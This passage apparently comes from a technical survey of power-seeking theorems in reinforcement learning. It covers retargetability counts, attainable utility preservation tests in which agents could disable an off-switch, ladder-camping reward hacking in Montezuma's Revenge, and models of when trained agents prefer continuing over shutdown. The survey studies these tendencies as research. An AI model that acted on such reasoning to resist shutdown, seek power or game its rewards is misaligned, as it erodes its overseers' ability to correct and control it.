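$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The larger $\beta$ is, the more $\hat r$ rewards being on the way to something good.

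Their main example has three states. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward $M$. It then returns to the common state. The agent can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, but each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible. If the stand-in reward gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1, the agent can earn 1 per step by staying there, compared with 21/102, or about 0.21, by completing circuits. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, any $\beta$ above about 0.06 causes this. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation,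 however slight, the same failure occurs in their example once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

They also show how a common way of learning rewards produces the mixture. Engineers show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function on the assumption that people judge only the rewards within each clip. If people also consider where a clip leaves the agent, and the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value $V_*$ plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

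Marklund and colleagues don't discuss measures of power, but the same mistake is easy to make when measuring it. Suppose people want only food and shelter, and a coin buys one unit of either. With weights uniform from 0 to 1, a usable coin adds 2/3 to its owner's score and a coin in a frozen bank account adds 0. If the analyst also lists money as a feature, the frozen coin adds 1/2 and the usable coin adds 3/4, because the usable coin's owner can spend it on either good or keep it. The gap shrinks from 2/3 to 1/4, although the measure was supposed to detect whether people can use their money.

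Some people want wealth for its own sake, so leaving money out of the reward can also be wrong. People's choices alone may not show whether they want money for itself, since a miser and a person saving for a house can behave alike for years. Rewarding progress is also sometimes harmless. Marklund and colleagues note that Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which policies are better. Marklund and colleagues' own theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition to be too strict for most real cases.

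A less artificial example comes from 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Climbing the ladder is useful only because it leads to the key, but the learned reward was already high while the agent was still on the ladder.

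### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to show how their counting results depend on what a goal rewards. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are so rare that the game was long considered very hard for learning programs.

The first feature is the player's first action, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the best one, the count is the same as for the five levers, so in at least four-fifths of each orbit, some other action is at least as good as going down. This count ignores what happens after the first action. If going down the ladder were the only way to survive, most goals about later outcomes would favour going down, but most goals about the first action would still favour something else.

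Next, they reward whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, because there are more rooms to be in and more combinations of points and items. Let $O_{\text{leave}}$ be the set of final screens that the player can reach only by leaving, and $O_{\text{stay}}$ the remaining reachable screens. The majority for leaving is at least $n$ to 1, where

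$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{|O_{\text{leave}}|}{|O_{\text{stay}}|} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. The player could also leave, come back and end on a screen that was reachable without leaving. Such screens belong to $O_{\text{stay}}$, so the formula can only understate how often the player leaves. Turner and Tadepalli don't calculate $n$, but argue that it is very large.

The last example uses featurized rewards. The features are the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets that the player holds at the end, and a goal gives each kind of item a weight. A player who stays in the first room can finish with one key or with nothing. A player who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's weight can be swapped with the weight of any of the other three items, so the guaranteed majority for leaving is 3 to 1. This ratio equals the number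 of other item types and is far smaller than the ratio for screens.

Turner and Tadepalli state this result for all weights, but their proof covers only positive ones. If every weight is negative, the best inventory is empty, and their agent chooses at random among the screens that show an empty inventory. Most of those screens are outside the first room, so the agent usually leaves, but for reasons unrelated to the items.

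With positive weights, the 3 to 1 ratio also understates how often a perfect player would leave. Turner and Tadepalli say that exploring three more rooms makes it possible to finish with both a sword and a key. Because items add up, having both beats having only a key under every positive set of weights, just as the fjord town beat the beach town. A perfect player would therefore always leave.

Real learning programs aren't perfect, and some can't be redirected at all. Turner and Tadepalli consider DQN, an influential 2015 method that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. DQN scored zero in published tests on this game, so they infer that it never reached the first key. If so, it never received an item reward during training and would have stayed in the first room however its engineers weighted the items, which means it is not retargetable.

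By contrast, a program that can explore the three extra rooms stays in the first room for the key only if the key has a higher weight than the sword, so exchanging the two weights sends it out to get the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 method that remembers promising places and returns to them before exploring further, solved the game. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable. They base their comparison on the programs' known abilities, since they did not train either one with different item weights.

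### StarCraft and unwanted resources

Turner applies the same reasoning to the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. He supposes that engineers train an agent against a fixed opponent and reward it for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end.

If all the weights are zero, the agent learns nothing and soon loses. If any weight is positive, a good training method produces an agent that gathers as much of that resource as it can, which requires surviving and expanding. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw away what it has and collect no more, and losing the game after that makes no difference to its reward.

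Permuting the weights never changes how many of them are negative, so either every weight vector in an orbit has a positive entry or none does. Any tendency to seek power therefore depends on which weights engineers might plausibly choose. If there are two resources and a coin toss decides the sign of each weight, three-quarters of the weight vectors contain a positive entry.

One reader objected that negative weights can also reward seeking power, particularly in competitive play. Suppose players start with large stockpiles and each wants to finish with as little as possible. An opponent could interfere with a player's attempts to get rid of resources, so the player might first build an army and cripple the opponent, then spend everything safely. Even without an opponent, a player might build factories to use up resources faster. The reader also recalled that early play in losing chess,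 where players try to lose their pieces, looks like an ordinary struggle for an advantage.

Turner agreed that other games would give different results. He had assumed a fixed opponent and the normal starting resources, which a player can use up by building one or two units, and he had not meant to make a claim about negative weights in general. The objection is still a good one, and it fits the example of the household's workshop, which kept most of its value when the household might not want what it made. Control over resources may remain valuable even when negative weights make the resources themselves undesirable.

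### Random goals as a guard against side effects

Before these theorems, Turner and others had tried different sets of goals in experiments on *attainable utility preservation*, a method for stopping an agent from doing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. The method penalizes the agent whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave the agent this reward:

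$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the assigned task, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could obtain for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike in POWER, gains and losses don't cancel in the penalty. If an action makes one goal easier and another harder by the same amount, the average stays the same, but both changes add to the penalty.

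By default, the method used 30 random auxiliary goals, with the reward for each state drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Turner and colleagues tested it in five small gridworlds, each with one opportunity to do harm. The agent could push a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt to break, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The learning agents trained for 6,000 episodes, taking random actions for the first 4,000.

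They also tested *relative reachability*, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. In effect, each of its auxiliary goals rewards a single state. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
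| Random goals, full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random goals, penalty only for losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random goals, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

These results are no evidence that one set of goals was better than the other, even though random goals appear to do better than single-state goals. The last two rows use random goals and fail exactly where relative reachability fails. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it does not penalise an agent for avoiding being switched off. It also compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted, and in that world the vase breaks. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it were corrected on both points.

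More surprisingly, five random goals were enough in the crate world, although none was specifically about crates. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is correlated with its ability to achieve others, so protecting its ability to achieve a few goals also protects its ability to achieve many others. That is plausible for the crate, because a random reward over states depends on where the crate is. If the goals depended only on the agent's own position, the crate would matter only if it blocked the agent's way.

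### A learned feature in a larger world

Giving every state its own random reward works when there are dozens of states, but *SafeLife*, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions. The agent moves through a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, and it can disrupt a pattern just by walking past. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) and wrote that penalties such as attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

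Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made the method work there by using featurized rewards. They first recorded what the agent saw as it acted at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, to reduce each screen to a single number, which was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and 3.9 million more learning its real task with the penalty.

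A cruder feature, tried for comparison, shrank the screen and summed the brightness of its parts with random weights. Both versions and a control agent with no penalty used PPO, a standard learning method. The tasks involved creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the side effects were changes to green cells, which neither the task nor the auxiliary reward singled out.

| Task | Side effects with the learned feature, relative to no penalty | Side effects with the random feature | Task reward with the learned feature |
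|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Slightly reduced | Higher than with no penalty |
| Remove cells | About 75% | No reduction | About the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Slightly worse than the learned feature | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 52% | 111% |

The last result for the random feature needs some caution because the same paragraph of the paper also says that this agent did extremely poorly on the task, although the paper's later discussion is consistent with the better figure. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting screen often prevented more damage in the three static tasks, but agents with this penalty earned less reward, and usually none in the fourth task.

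The learned feature did at least as well as the random one throughout, so the choice of feature made a difference. The learned feature may have captured something important about the patterns, or it may have been an easier reward to learn. Turner and colleagues found support for the second explanation when they used autoencoders that kept 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one and gave them random positive weights. Side effects usually increased, and the agents learned these auxiliary rewards less well. However, keeping 16 numbers showed promise when every episode used a new level.

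Adding goals didn't help either. More random goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in *SafeLife* one goal worked well and more than two worked poorly. Turner and colleagues could not explain this. A broader sample of goals would normally improve a perfect calculation, but here each goal added its own estimation errors. The penalty also seemed to speed up learning of the main task, so some of the improvement may not have come from preserving abilities.

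Turner and colleagues suggest that one goal could be enough because destroying a pattern makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve. When an action damages nearly every goal, it matters little which one the researcher samples. But the fjord town is better for some goals and the junction is better for others, so the result of comparing them depends on the weights those goals are allowed to have.

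## How likely each goal is taken to be

An average over goals depends on which goals are allowed and how much each one counts. There is usually more than one way to give every goal the same probability, so equal weighting is less neutral than it looks.

Suppose a traveller's goal gives weight $w$ to sea and $1-w$ to mountains. One modeller treats every value of $w$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the traveller prefers a beach town to a ski town half the time. Another describes goals by an exchange rate, $w/(1-w)$, which is the number of days in the mountains that are worth one day by the sea. If every rate from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the traveller prefers the beach town nine times in ten, because any rate above 1 favours the sea. The results differ even though both modellers use a uniform distribution, because equal steps in the exchange rate aren't equal steps in the weight.

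### Feature weights make rewards move together

The same thing happens when a modeller switches from separate rewards to feature weights. If the weights are independent, the rewards they produce usually aren't. The covariance of two rewards, which measures how far they rise and fall together across goals, is

$$\text{Cov}\big(R(s),R(s')\big) = \sum_{j,k} f_j(s)\,f_k(s')\,\text{Cov}(\alpha_j,\alpha_k)$$

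When the weights are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, this reduces to $\sigma^2$ times the sum of $f_k(s)f_k(s')$ over the features.

The beach and ski towns share no feature, so their rewards have a covariance of 0. The fjord town has both features. It shares the sea with the beach town, so their rewards have a covariance of $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. With weights uniform from 0 to 1, the fjord town's reward ranges from 0 to 2 and is most often near 1. A goal can no longer reward only the fjord town, because that town's reward always equals the sum of the other two.

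Correlation matters because a choice between similar things is worth little. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the rewards of two outcomes, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), with correlation $\rho$. As before, the larger is their mean, which averages 0 here, plus half the gap between them. The gap $X-Y$ has variance $2(1-\rho)$, and the average size of a normal variable with mean 0 is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Therefore

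$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,Y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

With three outcomes, each pair having correlation $\rho$, the average is exactly one and a half times as large.

| Correlation between outcomes | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.564 | 0.846 |
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.598 |
| 0.9 | 0.178 | 0.268 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single outcome scores 0 on this scale. Three outcomes with a correlation of 0.9 score less than two unrelated ones, but they score more if the correlation is below 5/9. Someone choosing among three nearly identical inns therefore has less power, by this measure, than someone choosing between a farm and a ship.

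As the cabin's shutter showed, splitting a state into copies that always have the same reward doesn't change the ranking. Splitting it into copies whose rewards are only highly correlated can. If the rewards of the shutter positions have a correlation of 0.9 and those of the two inns are independent, the cabin overtakes the inns at 17 positions. With normal rewards, the cabin eventually overtakes the inns at any correlation below 1, and a higher correlation only raises the number of positions needed. A modeller who expects people to ignore the shutter should therefore give its positions identical rewards.

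### Counting goals and weighing them

The retargetability theorems count the members of an orbit, and a count says nothing about how probable each member is. We can work out how much a difference in probability matters. Suppose $n$ swaps turn each goal that favours option $A$ into $n$ goals that favour option $B$, with no duplicates. Suppose also that no swap makes a goal more than $c$ times less probable. Each swapped set then has at least $1/c$ of the original set's probability, and the sets don't overlap, so

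$$\Pr(\text{favours } B) \;\geq\; \frac{n}{c}\,\Pr(\text{favours } A)$$

When all members of an orbit are equally likely, $c$ is 1 and the $n$-to-1 majority carries over. If $c$ is larger than $n$, the inequality no longer guarantees that $B$ is more likely.

Thorstad argues that for many agents the swapped goals are extremely improbable. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 arrangements of the four values, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. But his values come from his upbringing and moral understanding rather than from chance, so adding more crimes to the options hardly raises the chance that he will commit one. Here $n$ is 3, so if each swap made the values a million times less likely, the guarantee for crime would be only three parts in a million.

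He expects the same of a superintelligent system, which he thinks would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. The theorems can neither support nor refute this prediction about training. Turner had already conceded that engineers are probably far more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. The disagreement is therefore about the size of $c$, which depends on where an agent's goals come from.

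### Simpler goals count for more

One proposal for weighting goals is a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to goals that are easier to describe. Each extra bit in the shortest computer program that computes a goal halves the goal's probability, so a goal whose shortest program is 20 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 30 bits long.

When Ofer proposed that simpler goals should get more weight, Turner replied that his definitions could accommodate this. POWER and optimality share work with any goal distribution, so with a simplicity prior they would measure whatever tendencies exist under it. This defends the definitions, but it doesn't show that the tendency to keep options open still holds under such a prior.

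Turner later argued that some of it does. A program for a goal that favours the smaller set of options can be turned into a program for the swapped goal by adding instructions that swap the rewards. If the instructions take $k$ bits, the swapped goal is at most $2^k$ times less probable than the original. In the inequality above, $n$ is 1 and $c$ is $2^k$. With $k = 10$ and no ties, goals that favour the larger set have a total probability of at least 1/1,025. This lower bound is far below a majority, but Turner expected the true figure to be much higher, because many goals that favour the larger set have short programs of their own.

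He later withdrew his claim that $k$ doesn't depend on the environment. He had argued that a short program could find a suitable swap by trying every permutation, but the program needs a description of the environment to test each one, and the length of that description counts toward $k$. The guarantee is therefore weaker in more complicated environments.

In the discussion of the pixel example, Shah went further and suggested that for every goal that favours giving up control, there are $N$ goals that favour keeping it, each at most slightly more complex. A commenter pointed out that a program also has to specify which of the $N$ swaps to use, which takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. With 1,024 swaps, the extra 10 bits make each swapped goal 1,024 times less probable, which cancels the advantage in numbers.

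Shah accepted this and argued instead that keeping control would be at worst slightly less likely than giving it up. The commenter replied that the program must still describe the environment and check the swaps, which takes well over 100 bits even in a simple case, so the lower bound that the proof guarantees is smaller than $2^{-100}$. Shah then retracted his original claim, although he still thought that similar results would probably hold in practice. The retraction removes an argument for the tendency but is not evidence against it, because, as the commenter had noted, the true probability might be much higher than the proof showed.

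Under a simplicity prior, a choice that is better for most goals may be no more likely to be better than the alternative. Suppose each goal rewards only one place, and its program is just that place's name. The village has the one-bit name 0, and the harbour, the island, East and West have the three-bit names 100, 101, 110 and 111. Avoiding the village is better for four goals, and entering it is better for one. But the village goal has a probability of 1/2 and the others have 1/8 each, so the two choices are equally likely to be better.

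Giving the short name to East instead would raise the chance of avoiding the village to 7/8, even though this changes only the language in which the modeller writes the goals and not the roads. A blog post on *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* proves a similar result for a model of training that leaves an AI system with one of several value functions. If even one possible value function is catastrophic, some choice of programming language makes a catastrophe as close to certain as one likes, and another makes it as unlikely as one likes.

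One way to build such a language is to reserve almost all short programs for one chosen goal. The computer outputs that goal unless a program begins with ten zeros, in which case it runs the rest normally. It can still compute everything an ordinary computer can, but a program made of random bits produces the chosen goal at least 99.9% of the time.

Changing the language can change the probability a simplicity prior assigns by a huge factor, even though it changes the length of any shortest program by at most a constant number of bits. That bound is the usual defence of simplicity priors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes a related problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a simplicity prior to predict its environment. Some choices of language make AIXI misbehave drastically, and no theorem limits the effect. AIXI's prior covers environments instead of goals,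 but the modeller has the same freedom to choose the language in both cases.

Nobody would choose the rigged language in practice, and the blog post suggests looking for one that matches what is easy to learn in a particular training process. A commenter questioned whether simplicity is the right guide at all, because training uses an enormous amount of data and what a system learns to value could be about as complex as that data.

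### Three models of an unknown goal

Other researchers do not use description length and make different assumptions about what an unknown agent wants. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which choices randomly selected desires would favour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. The table compares their assumptions with Tarsney's, which are described above.

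| Model | What a goal scores | How likely each goal is |
|---|---|---|
| Gallow | Complete ways the world could turn out, including what the agent chose | Every world has the same average value, values are symmetric around that average, and worlds are independent of one another |
| Tarsney | A finite list of three or more final outcomes | Swapping values doesn't change a goal's probability, no region of goals has probability zero, and total indifference has probability zero |
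| Krakovna and Kramar | States, with no negative rewards | Every goal that makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal is equally likely |

### Randomly selected desires

Gallow begins with one-off decisions. Between any two options, an agent with randomly selected desires is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If the value of each world follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of an option $A$ has a standard deviation of

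$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. This is $\sigma$ for an option with a certain result and about 0.71$\sigma$ for a fair coin toss between two worlds. Options whose values vary more across goals are more often the best, and also more often the worst. The agent is therefore biased towards options that leave less to chance, as in the earlier example of the quiet and noisy rooms. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, the three options have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29%. When worlds record the agent's choice, each of three options is best at least a quarter of the time.

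This bias depends on the worlds being independent. If a coin toss decides which of two similar rooms a traveller gets, and their rewards have a correlation of 0.9, the option's standard deviation is 0.97$\sigma$ instead of the 0.71$\sigma$ it would be under independence. The toss is then nearly as likely to be chosen as a certain result.

In decisions with several steps, Gallow finds a bias towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others. If the values of the five prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, today's is the best one time in five.

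He also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. In his example, an agent that changes its desires will certainly pick $a$, while one that keeps them can pick $a$ or $b$. Even if the agent may care about the change itself, keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves only one. If the outcomes' values are identically distributed, it keeps its desires two times in three.

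A bias towards having choices can lead an agent to risk its survival, as Gallow shows with Russian roulette. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose there are at most ten rounds and the agent is equally likely to adopt any complete plan. Only one of the 11 plans starts with the safe option, so the agent plays at least once with probability 10/11.

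The result is strange because Gallow lets an agent value surviving after three rounds differently from surviving after four. If the agent cared only about being alive or dead, and was equally likely to prefer either, it would take the safe option half the time. Gallow defends the finer description by arguing that real agents may care about how they reach a result. That is a good reason to allow such desires, but it doesn't justify making the value of each record of play independent of the others. He concludes that random desires don't generally favour survival, technology or resources, and that his three biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would be catastrophic by default.

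### Agents that are easy or hard to please

Tarsney proves that his weaker assumptions can't rank every pair of positions. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. From one position, an agent can veto one outcome and get one of the other nine at random. From the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, and each of the rest has a probability of 1/12.

| Kind of goal | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
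|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Swapping values between outcomes doesn't settle which position is better, because every member of the first goal's orbit favours the veto and every member of the second goal's orbit favours the boost. The answer depends on how much probability each orbit gets, which Tarsney's assumptions don't specify. He concludes that a definition of power that doesn't account for where goals come from must either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

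A position that offers a swapped copy of another position's options, plus extra ones, isn't necessarily more likely to attract the agent. In Tarsney's example, one choice leads to a single lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The alternative offers two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. The first swaps the single lottery's probabilities for outcomes 1 and 2, and the second is extra. But the agent still prefers the single lottery whenever it values outcome 1 above outcome 2, which happens half the time. The extra lottery doesn't change this because it only shifts more probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2, which appeals only to an agent that would already reject the single lottery.

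A stronger result is that an agent will almost certainly choose one position over another if, whatever its goal, the first lets it improve on everything available from the second. Tarsney's example is money or energy that helps with any goal. The ability to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good as any other position. Tarsney therefore thinks power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power than when it would be one of many competitors, each facing drawbacks and risks.

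### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar start from the objection that training shapes an agent's goals. They suppose that an agent behaves optimally in training and then enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited before. Rewards for states it has never visited don't affect whether its past behaviour was optimal, so swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the training, as the counting theorem requires.

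In the new situation, the agent can shut down or continue. Shutdown leads to a terminal state that gives its reward once, while other states can give theirs repeatedly. If shutdown is best, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent could revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of any such state then makes continuing better. With $n$ such states, continuing is better for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each orbit.

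Shutdown gives its reward only once, which makes the tendency much stronger than this guarantee implies. Suppose the agent can either shut down or go directly to any of three places and stay there, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and independent uniform rewards from 0 to 1. Staying at a place forever is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times the largest of the three places' rewards, which is true for one goal in 4,000. If shutdown gave its reward every day, as the village does, it would be best for one goal in four.

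The result depends on several stated assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is patient, and that its goal is a random choice from those that fit. The last seems the least secure, since there is no uniform distribution over rewards with no upper limit. However, the count still works for any distribution that makes the swapped goals equally likely.

The paper's own example suggests that rewards for new states aren't interchangeable in practice. In the video game *CoinRun*, an agent was trained on levels with a coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both getting the coin and reaching the end fit the training, so the example shows how an agent can learn the wrong goal. But if the rewards were interchangeable, the agent would have been as likely to head for many other places. Instead, it relied on a feature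 that the old and new levels shared. An agent that relies on shared features might also treat shutdown in a new situation as it treated similar events in training, which could make it either more or less willing to shut down.

### Choosing goals to train on

The probability of each goal is also a practical question in *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, where a trained agent must pursue a new reward function without further training. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) trains an agent on many random reward functions. A neural network compresses the rewards that each function gives to a sample of states into a short code, and the agent learns to choose actions based on the code. The method needs a distribution over random reward functions, and the paper calls the choice of distribution "an open design decision".

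*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) studies agents that prepare for later tasks by learning a set of features and a family of policies to go with them. Earlier comparisons had found that two established kinds of feature did best on average. The paper instead derives mathematically which features give the highest expected performance on the later tasks. It uses a model of those tasks that assumes little about them, and considers policies that keep a good deal of randomness. Under these assumptions, the best features are the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the rewards.

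In both cases, changing the distribution of goals changes what the agent prepares for, and therefore how well it performs on a given task. This differs from a change in POWER, which assumes the best policy for every goal and compares starting positions. An agent trained only on goals about the sea might do badly in the mountains even though it can reach them. To measure power with such an agent, a researcher would have to start it in different places with the same distribution of goals and compare its average scores. These scores would be closer to Turner and colleagues' variant for imperfect planners, and would reflect both the agent's training and its starting position.

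## How bounds and scale change the average

A goal's influence on an average depends on the size of its rewards as well as its probability. If two goals are equally likely but one has rewards of up to 1,000 and the other has rewards of at most 1, the average mostly reflects the first. But multiplying all of a goal's rewards by 1,000 doesn't change what someone with that goal should do, so a modeller can't work out which scale to use from the person's behaviour.

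### Why rewards need limits

Turner and colleagues define POWER only for goal distributions in which rewards have a lower and an upper limit, because otherwise the average may not exist. Suppose the village's daily reward is $1/u$, where $u$ is a uniform draw from 0 to 1 that differs from goal to goal. Half of the goals give the village less than 2, and only one in ten gives it more than 10. But one in a million gives it more than a million, and such rare goals add so much that the average is infinite. If rewards in East and West follow the same distribution, their averages are infinite too, and POWER can't rank the village against the towns. A random sample of goals would still give each place a finite score, but the scores would keep jumping as the sample grew to include more extreme goals.

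Capping the village's reward at $M$ gives it a finite average of $1+\ln M$, but the choice of cap can change how the village ranks. Suppose a nearby farm gives a reward of 10 a day under every goal. The village averages 7.9 with a cap of 1,000 and 14.8 with a cap of a million. Raising the cap therefore moves the village's average above the farm's, although with either cap the village is better than the farm for only one goal in ten.

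Limits on reward guarantee a finite average, but they aren't necessary. A bell curve has no limits, yet its average is finite because extreme values are so rare. Optimality share doesn't need limits, and Turner and colleagues prove results about it for any distribution. If the village, East and West each give a reward of $1/u$, a patient traveller still does best in one of the towns for two-thirds of goals.

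The limits on reward also affect which differences in POWER count as small. The earlier bound of $1-\gamma$ on the difference across a reversible move becomes $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between $b$ and $c$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, allowing rewards from 0 to 1,000 raises the bound from 0.01 to 10.

### Rescaling one goal

Doubling all rewards under every goal, or adding the same constant to them, doesn't change the order of states by POWER. Doubling the rewards doubles every state's POWER. Adding a constant $d$ raises the total future reward by $d\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by the factor in front of the formula turns this increase into $d$, so every state's POWER rises by $d$.

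Shifting the range of rewards can change the ratio between two POWER scores, however. With rewards from 0 to 1, the village has a POWER of 1/2 and the pair of towns has 2/3, which is a third more. With rewards from −1 to 1, the scores are 0 and 1/3, so the same ratio is undefined. Celsius temperatures have the same limitation, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

Rescaling a single goal can change how options rank. Suppose option A lets an agent reach outcome $x$ or outcome $y$, while option B leads only to $z$. Three goals are equally likely, and each rewards a different outcome. The table shows the effect of increasing the reward for $z$ while the other two rewards stay at 1.

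| Reward for $z$ | Score of A | Score of B | Share of goals for which A is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

An agent that wants $z$ should choose B whether $z$ pays 1 or 3, and the other two goals haven't changed, so A's optimality share stays at 2/3. But B's average overtakes A's once $z$ pays more than 2.

More generally, let $p_i$ be the probability of goal $i$, let $d_i$ be A's lead over B under that goal (negative if B is ahead), and let $c_i$ be the number by which a modeller multiplies the goal's rewards. Then

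$$\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B)=\sum_i p_i\,c_i\,d_i$$

If A is ahead under one goal and B under another, a large enough $c_i$ for either goal decides the sign of the sum. So an average ranks two options independently of scale only when the lower-ranked option isn't ahead under any goal. The traveller with keys to houses in both East and West is never behind the traveller with only the key to East, so their ranking doesn't depend on scale. The ranking of the village and the towns does, because the village is ahead under some goals and the towns under others.

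The theorems about swapped rewards still hold, because a swap moves a large reward like any other. If $z$ has a reward of 3, the orbit of the goal distribution also contains a version in which $x$ has that reward and one in which $y$ does. A scores higher in those two versions and B scores higher in the original, so A scores higher in most of the orbit. That majority doesn't help a modeller who has good reason to think that $z$ has the large reward.

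### What counts as zero

Shifting rewards preserves the comparison between an agent's options only when the shift applies to all of them. Suppose an agent can shut down, which always gives a reward of 0, or survive, which leads to one outcome whose daily reward is drawn uniformly from a range. If the range is 0 to 1, survival gives an average reward of 1/2 a day. If the range is −1 to 1, the average is 0, the same as for shutdown.

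If the shutdown reward is drawn from the same range and the agent receives it every day, shifting the range changes the value of both options equally. If the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, the shift again affects which option is best, because an agent that survives receives the added constant every day. The table gives the share of goals for which shutdown is best at $\gamma = 0.9$.

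| Range of rewards | Shutdown always pays 0 | Shutdown pays a draw every day | Shutdown pays a draw once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 19/20 |

The range of possible rewards affects the example based on Krakovna and Kramar's model, in which shutdown gave a reward once and three other places gave one every day. Shutdown was best for one goal in 4,000, but their model excludes negative rewards. With rewards from −1 to 1, shutdown is best for about one goal in eight, and with rewards from −1 to 0, it is best for 86% of goals.

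A modeller who sets the reward for shutdown at 0 and all other rewards above 0 assumes that every possible goal favours existing over not existing. That may be reasonable for some agents, but it is a claim about their goals, not a neutral choice of units.

### Rewards that cancel out along the way

A subtler change is possible when a reward may depend on the whole *transition*, meaning the current state, the action and the next state. Let $\Phi$, called a *potential*, assign a number to each state. *Potential-based shaping* replaces a reward function $R$ with

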